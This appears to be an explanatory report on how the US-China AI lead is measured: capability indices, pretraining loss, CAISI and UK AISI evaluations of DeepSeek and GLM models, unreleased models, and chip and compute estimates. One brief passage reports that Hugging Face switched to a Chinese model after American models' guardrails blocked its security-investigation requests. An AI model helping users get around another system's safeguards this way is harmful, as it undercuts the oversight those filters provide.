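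dprkay's reading of METR's graph shows how the faster pace changes the meaning of a gap. Two unreleased models on it differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points from public models with the same dates. At 29 points a year, that is three weeks of progress. At Anthropic's earlier pace it would have been between five and six weeks.

One company can speed up without the country's frontier speeding up. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Epoch AI's data on public models to mid-August 2026 show no acceleration beyond the 14-point trend. The best public model then, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 points, 2 points below the trend line on 13 August. That gap is within the normal scatter, but it gives no sign of a doubling.

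*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, offers an explanation that fits both findings. The frontier's pace roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI, which was then in front, doubled its pace. Anthropic's pace did not double until late 2025. The two doublings therefore happened at different companies, and the frontier itself has not sped up twice. But Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, and still is, so it has caught up and now sets the frontier's pace. If nostalgebraist is right, 14 points a year was a reasonable rate for converting the American lead into months up to the summer of 2026, but it may be too slow for the period since.

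The forward lag depends partly on why Anthropic sped up. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which means training a model with rewards for solving problems, later than OpenAI did. A follower could do the same and speed up in turn. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this would make progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. If METR is right, the developer with the best models gains the most, and a follower with weaker models would not soon match its pace.

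### A second measure of pace

Benchmarks are not the only way to measure a change of pace. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage of next-token prediction, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens,

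loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Unlike a benchmark, the loss does not saturate.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A difference of 0.02 between two models is therefore about 11 months of progress at the old pace and about seven weeks at the new one.

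A sevenfold speed-up in loss does not mean a sevenfold speed-up in capability because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Measured by loss, there was no lag between them, but at 14 points a year the frontier would take about 19 months to gain those 22 points.

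METR has also offered a hypothesis for why the loss shows a sharp break in 2026 when the ECI does not. In a research note of 5 December, its staff suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss scores a model on one token at a time, whereas on a benchmark the model can write many tokens before it answers. Capability measures can also differ from one another in pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four such measures had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, had not.

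Sources also disagree about whether the new pace in loss will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once, in a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. On this reading, the steep part of the curve reflects a one-time release of delayed improvements, and converting gaps in 2027 at the 2026 pace will give too few months. Lorica reports that Pachocki, by contrast, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

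## How the choice of tests and models changes the result

A lag in months depends on test scores, which depend on which tests an evaluator runs, how it runs them and which models it has access to. For example, CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's tests implied a lag of two months.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains. It gave equal weight to each domain, and to each benchmark within a domain. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

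| Domain | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 10% | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 79% | 46% | 33 |
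| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 6.7% | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99% | 96% | 3 |

CAISI combined the results with the simplest form of item response theory, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the factor could be from about 11 to 18.

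Claude Opus 4.6, then about two months old, scored 999. The lag of eight months is the age of GPT-5, the model that V4 Pro performed most like. But V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model with a similar score, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them.

Most of the gap comes from three benchmarks. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by an average of 4 points on the other six. CAISI weights the benchmarks by domain, which gives those three half of the total. GPT-5.5's average score is 20 points higher with CAISI's weights and 14 points higher if all nine benchmarks count equally. Weighting by domain is still sensible, because otherwise mathematics would make up a third of the result simply from having three of the nine tests.

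The two models' similar scores in mathematics are weak evidence that they are equally good at it. Both scores are close to the maximum, and OTIS-AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 3 points is about one problem.

The two software benchmarks are harder to reconcile. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model fixes problems that users reported in real open-source projects. In PortBench, it rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the new version. The gap is 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 34 on PortBench. The ceiling on scores explains little of this difference, because the PortBench gap is still nearly four times as large after both gaps are converted to the logistic scale.

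Contamination could explain some of this difference. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the model can partly recall answers instead of working them out. The code behind SWE-Bench Verified is public, including the programmers' fix for each problem, while CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it. Contamination narrows a gap only if the follower's model benefits more than the leader's, which is possible here but not proven. V4 Pro may also be worse at long, unfamiliar jobs. The largest gap is on the hacking puzzles, which are public, and this supports that explanation.

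### How DeepSeek's own results gave two months

DeepSeek chose a different set of benchmarks. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, V4 Pro scored 93.5 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the highest score in the comparison. It was rated 3,206 in Codeforces programming contests, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 3,168. On a February 2026 mathematics competition it scored 95.2, just behind GPT-5.4 at 97.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 96.2. From DeepSeek's data, CAISI judged V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which gives the two-month lag.

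DeepSeek did not claim that figure itself. Its technical report, in a passage Willison quotes, puts V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests and slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek based its estimate of a three-to-six-month gap on these results. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in its review of *DeepSeek-V4*, wrote that the true distance "feels further". DeepSeek also published some unflattering results, such as V4 Pro's score of 57.9 on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6.

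Most of DeepSeek's best results come from short problems with answers that a program can check. Chinese models had been close to the frontier on such problems for some time. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, against 91.8% for GPT-5, and was half a point behind GPT-5 on a test of general knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5%. An evaluator who ran only the first two tests would have found no clear American lead.

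### Objections to CAISI's method

An obvious objection to CAISI's results is that CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two governments in the race. In an online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter thought that DeepSeek had probably tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks. The commenter also offered a reading less charitable to the US government, in which it had found American models to be the best on tests that only it could run. Tests of long tasks are easy to get wrong, and an evaluator can tilt the result by overlooking more bugs when testing some models than others. The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluator had reached the opposite conclusion.

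CAISI's design partly addresses this problem. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not later drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. Only two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are non-public. Leaving both out reduces GPT-5.5's lead in plain averages from 20 points to 13, so about two-thirds of the gap remains on tests that other evaluators can repeat.

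Bugs are harder to rule out. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which shows that the model was running properly. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, so it would not reveal a fault in the software used for long tasks, where the gaps are largest. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's 32% score on the hacking puzzles from a subset of them.

Committing to a set of tests in advance also doesn't settle which tests belong in it. Someone decided that hacking and abstract puzzles should each make up a fifth of the result. That much weight on hacking makes sense for an evaluator concerned with national security, but not for a company choosing a model for its accounts department.

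### GLM-5.2 and the length of a task

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared another Chinese model, released in June, with the American frontier. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore six months behind overall but four months behind at hacking.

Part of the apparent drop in China's overall lag, from eight months to six, probably comes from the change of tests. On the seven benchmarks outside hacking that CAISI ran on both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about 2 points of each other. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on the hacking puzzles, by 7 points. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, which carried a fifth of the weight in May and on which V4 Pro did badly.

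The four-month lag at hacking also makes GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier than it was. A backward lag compares GLM-5.2 with the frontier of February, so it leaves out the sharp improvement American models made at hacking in April. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%.

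Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking separately and got similar results. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each on a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts per task. The second was a set of simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

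| Model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the long attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | more than 7 months |

The last figure is a minimum, because V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier when it came out seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. A model may also stall halfway because it can't keep to a plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. Even so, both Chinese models were further behind on the longer test, which fits CAISI's results on PortBench. As more benchmarks move to long tasks, measured lags will tend to grow even if the models stay the same.

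### Prompts, agent software and safeguards

Small choices in how to run a test can matter as much as the choice of test. For its mathematics benchmarks in July, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt. All five models in CAISI's results scored between 95% and 100% on those benchmarks, so a change of prompt could move a model from first place to last.

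On longer tasks, a model works through a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. CAISI gives every model the same simple scaffold and the same budget, which is 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking puzzles. Text the model writes is weighted much more heavily than text it reads. This makes the conditions equal, but it can hold back a model that needs more attempts or whose developer trained it with a different scaffold. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because the institute did not try to get the best performance from each one.

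Two evaluators' scores for the same model can differ by about as much as the scores of two different models. DeepSeek reported a score of 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, while CAISI measured 74%. CAISI measured 81% for GPT-5.5, so the two models look about equal if DeepSeek's figure is used for V4 Pro. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. Comparing scores from different evaluators is therefore a poor way to estimate how far one model lags another.

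Access to a model also limits which tests an evaluator can run. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot AI had not yet published its weights, and they could run only a few tests because of how the company hosted the model. Their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

In these comparisons, both institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off. These safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests, are turned on in the public versions. Turning them off is the right choice for measuring a lead in capability, since a developer can remove its own filters, but it overstates what an ordinary customer can do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used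 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because guardrails on American models had blocked its requests.

Filters on public models can also affect developers' own comparisons. In August 2026 Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. If Z.ai tested the public versions of the American models, filters may have lowered their scores.

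### Models that outsiders cannot test

These results come from models that an evaluator could access, and adding one more model can change the measured lead considerably. CAISI's May evaluation covered publicly released models, but its July report also included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5, the best generally available American model in the report, was 19 points ahead of GLM-5.2, and Mythos Preview was 36 points ahead.

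The correction for the six weeks that Anthropic had Mythos Preview before its launch applies to any model. Suppose the leader had a model for *h*ₗ months before releasing it, and the follower had its matching model for *h*ᶠ months. Then

real lag = public lag + *h*ₗ − *h*ᶠ.

This formula uses the leader's delay for a model from months ago. If the leader has recently started holding its models back for longer, the formula will not reflect the change until the follower catches up with those models.

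If the leader cancels a release or restricts it indefinitely, the follower can appear to be ahead when it is still behind. Suppose the two improve at the same steady pace, six months apart, and both release everything they make. On 1 January the leader stops releasing models but keeps developing them. The public lag stays at six months until 1 July, when the follower matches the leader's last public model. After that, the follower has the best public model, although it is still six months behind the leader's unreleased models.

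Something like this may have begun in the autumn of 2026. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

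There is public evidence of what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. It is much harder to say how many months ahead of public models they are. By dprkay's reading, the two unreleased Anthropic models in METR's data were only about three weeks of progress away from public ones. Mills's sources may have had newer models in mind, or abilities that Anthropic's index measures poorly.

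Comparisons between companies have the same problem. A company that releases each model as soon as it is ready will seem to gain on one that spends three months testing, even if their research progresses equally fast. A country's lead depends only on its best model, so one American company with a strong unreleased model is enough to make the lag measured from public models shorter than the real lag.

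Which lag to use depends on the question. UK AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. The length of that time depends on when the follower publishes its weights. If the question is who will build the next generation of models first, developers' internal models matter more, because developers use them in their own research.

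### What is known of unreleased Chinese models

Outsiders know very little about unreleased Chinese models. In August 2026, according to Axios, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it would give access only to selected security partners. ChinaTalk's review of V4 also mentioned a recent trend among Chinese companies away from open-weight releases. Neither report shows that a Chinese developer has an internal model far ahead of its public ones, but American developers are evidently no longer the only ones delaying releases.

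Official records don't help much. Chinese developers must register models with the government, but ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* explains that the registry exists to monitor AI's effect on public opinion and social stability. The registry leaves out unpublished research and systems that companies use only internally. It also lists model families, not versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry.

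Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* used a less direct method, examining advertisements from six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, for clues about their plans and constraints. The postings show, for example, that the companies still rely on Nvidia chips, but they cannot show how capable an unreleased model is.

The follower's delay in the formula is therefore unknown. If most Chinese companies still release their models within a few weeks of finishing them, the public lag in late 2026 was probably shorter than the real lag. This is a reasonable guess, given the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody outside the companies can quantify the difference.

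### Why the lead narrowed and widened in the same season

In October 2026 China Daily reported that the lead was narrowing, citing Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also from Tom's Hardware, reported an estimate by Mozilla.

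The nine-month figure is weak evidence that the lag has grown. It is an upper limit on how far Chinese models may fall behind, and it is only one month more than CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro and two months more than Epoch AI's average since 2023. The lag has been as long as 14 months in that time.

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that ranked Kimi K3 third in July, provides better evidence. Its Intelligence Index combines many benchmarks into one score. By early December, the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese model had 47, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. In January, the best Chinese model had been only 4 points behind, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu.

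In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA-Diamond from its index because the best models had saturated it, and gave more weight to private questions to prevent gaming. Version 5.0 followed around the start of November. Huxiu reports that private questions make up 60% of the new score and complex agent tasks 55%. V4 Pro did worst on these kinds of test in CAISI's evaluation. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese-language essay on why American models are ahead again, notes that one Kimi model fell from fourth under the previous version to twelfth. 祁 thinks the new tests are fairer because they may reveal weaknesses that the old ones missed.

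Huxiu's figures make it possible to separate some of the effects. The gap was 12 points when version 5.0 began and 18 in early December. The earlier increase from 4 points to 12 reflects both new models and new tests, and points on the old and new indexes are not equivalent. Comparing the same models' scores under both versions, which Raschka (2026) records in an online gallery of models, would best isolate the effect of the new tests. The increase from 12 to 18 is easier to interpret because it happened within version 5. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

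Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% came from LiveBench in September, before those American releases. The same calculation gives 28% on the December index. LiveBench's ceiling and the later date explain some of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the tasks, since LiveBench uses questions with known answers and more than half of the index comes from complex agent tasks. According to the news site ChinaTechNews.com, Bloomberg Intelligence in July linked the narrowing in June to GLM-5.2, which had topped a ranking for agentic coding. CAISI put the same model six months behind.

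The 6-point increase since early November is the best evidence that the American lead among public models really grew in the autumn, because both countries' models were scored on essentially the same tests. But the increase covers only one round of releases, and the next strong Chinese model could reverse some of it just as quickly.

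## How computing power is counted and compared

Analysts estimate how many chips the United States and China have because compute helps determine what each side can build next, while benchmarks can only compare existing models. Published ratios range between 5 to 1 and about 25 to 1 in America's favor, and one estimate comparing a leading American developer with a Chinese counterpart is only 3.5 to 1. The estimates differ mostly because analysts count different things, though the errors in the Chinese figures are also large.

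### Putting different chips on one scale

A simple chip count doesn't reflect differences in computing power between chips. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs data.

Trackers usually correct for this by converting every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI uses the rule

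H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak operations per second ÷ the H100's),

where the operations are calculations on 8-bit numbers, a low precision that is common in AI. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many of these per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

The rule uses a chip's specifications, not its speed in practice, and it ignores memory. Ignoring memory matters little for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, but it matters more for inference, because a chip has to reread the model's parameters for each token it writes. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power but fast memory. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e even though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference.

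A gap between two chips can disappear depending on which specification is compared. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The B300 performs 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second, but only 3.4 times as many per dollar if the Huawei chip costs $20,000. The two are equal in memory speed per dollar. Nvidia's software is more mature, so the gap in real use is probably wider than the gap in specifications.

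Electrical power is easier to observe than chips. OpenAI has disclosed that its compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to a rise from 103,000 H100e to 1.7 million. Compute grew 17 times while power grew less than 10 times, because newer chips are more efficient. A comparison in megawatts therefore overstates the relative compute of the side with older chips. A Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 920 for OpenAI.

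A single training run is usually measured by its total number of operations, which equals the chips' combined peak speed multiplied by the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed achieved. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If the Horinger data center, which has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, ran for 90 days at 30% of its peak speed, it would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, is about 14 times as powerful, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and could finish the same run in a little over six days. Outsiders rarely know how long a run lasted or how efficiently it used the chips, so they can estimate the size of a data center more reliably than the size of a run inside it.

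Comparisons of spending have to account for differences in price. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reported that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. It also estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. At those prices, a 4-to-1 gap in spending becomes a gap of about 6.4 to 1 in compute bought.

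### How outsiders estimate the totals

Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's chips begin with the chipmakers' accounts. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue by average prices to estimate the number of chips sold, and uses statements by Nvidia and financial analysts to help assign them to buyers. It then checks the result against each buyer's total investment. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's investment than the year before, even though Meta was expanding in AI. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of the share to about 13%.

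This method counts chips when Nvidia delivers them, often to a company that assembles servers, so they may not be running in a data center until months later. The delay matters because, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A ratio that uses a recent figure for one country and an older one for the other can therefore be badly wrong.

Other methods avoid company accounts. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate which country chips end up in, which is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates 170 megawatts for the computing equipment and a cost of $6.4 billion, based on satellite images, a model of cooling equipment's power use, company disclosures, and knowledge of Huawei's chips.

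The size of the errors depends on what a company reveals. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute five American developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
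| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI's range is narrow because it ran its own large data centers, whose capacity outsiders can estimate directly. Google owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, but it divided them among DeepMind, search, advertising and cloud customers, and outsiders don't know DeepMind's exact share.

Some of these errors cancel out in a ratio. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has probably overestimated how many chips several buyers have, and the ratios between them may still be right. Errors in estimates of smuggling do not cancel out, because they affect only China's total.

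### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk added up every way in which Chinese developers could have obtained compute.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely, mostly abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
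| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated this in two ways. The first started from chips that prosecutors and journalists have alleged went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which come to almost 300,000 H100e. About half of these come from one American case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI allowed for false allegations and assumed that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by how much each sells, which gave 700,000.

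Both calculations depend on guesses about activity that the people involved are trying to hide. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 on news of the Supermicro case alone. Trade records independently suggest that the quantities are large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

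Remote access is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total and the least certain. Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centers, especially in Southeast Asia, and American export rules generally allow it. ChinaTalk doubted that developers could use these chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that delay should not be much of a barrier and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad probably matter more. The reader is probably right about the delay, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another.

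ChinaTalk also worked backward from demand. Nick Corvino estimated the compute Chinese companies needed to train and run their models, then divided it by the share of installed chips in use at any moment. This also gave about 2.8 million H100e, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the result depends on the assumed share. Corvino used 20% but thought anything from 10% to 30% was plausible. The total would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

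The units in official Chinese figures are ambiguous. Another reader pointed ChinaTalk to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The total is about 800,000 H100e if these are 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if they are 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast. The larger number would be close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

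### Why published ratios disagree

The ratio of American to Chinese AI compute can be about 13 to 1 or 5 to 1, depending on what counts as Chinese compute. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled and rented chips, which makes the ratio about 13 to 1. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips lowers it to about 8 to 1. ChinaTalk's total for China, which also includes remote access, is 14% of the world's compute and lowers the ratio to 5 to 1. The true national ratios would be somewhat higher, because other American companies own chips too.

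Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, put US compute at ten times China's, measured in total operations. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US share of compute as 77% and China's as 12%. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organization Forethought, put the US advantage at about 9 to 1. Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, put it at about 7 to 1 in November 2026.

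| Source | Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 25 to 1 | Compute that Nvidia and Huawei will produce in 2026 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 to 1 | Total operations in each country, 2025 |
| Parrack | 9 to 1 | AI compute in each country, October 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 7 to 1 | Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 |
| RAND | 6 to 1 | Total compute capacity, 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | Advanced chips suitable for AI, 2024 |
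| Parrack | 3.5 to 1 | A leading American developer and a Chinese counterpart |

The AI Futures Project's ratio is lower partly because it is older and includes smuggled chips. The project estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced chips in 2024 and China had 15%, and expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027. So far, the American share of new compute has risen. 何 puts it at 78% in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022. The AI Futures Project noted that a count of more than 500 AI supercomputers found a similar split between the countries. But the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on such systems, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify.

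The 25-to-1 ratio for production shows how much China depends on foreign chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Some of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei could then use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These figures compare the two countries only roughly, because Nvidia sells its chips around the world and both countries have other chipmakers.

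### Concentration and pooling

No developer can use all of its country's compute. At the end of 2025, the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates together used about 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of the world's total, and OpenAI used about 9%. The rest went to other companies and to uses such as recommending videos and targeting ads. RAND argues that a large national total still matters because it lets a country deploy AI widely and try more approaches.

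Parrack's two ratios imply that compute is already more concentrated in China than in the United States. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, but its leading developer has only 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, the Chinese developer's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times the American developer's share.

China could narrow the gap further by pooling its chips in a single project. In the *AI 2027* scenario, it pools two-thirds of its compute, equal to 10% of the world's, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. The American lead is 5 to 1 between the countries but only 1.5 or 2 to 1 between their largest projects. More recent figures make the gap look even smaller. Two-thirds of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to China is about 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

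Pooling would be difficult. Over a third of that compute is remote, in data centers that Chinese companies do not all control. The rest is a mix of Huawei and Nvidia chips, and Nvidia would not repair clusters of smuggled ones. American companies could also combine their chips, or keep buying faster. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The AI Futures Project considers its scenario generous to China because the scenario assumes that China centralizes quickly and the United States hardly does.

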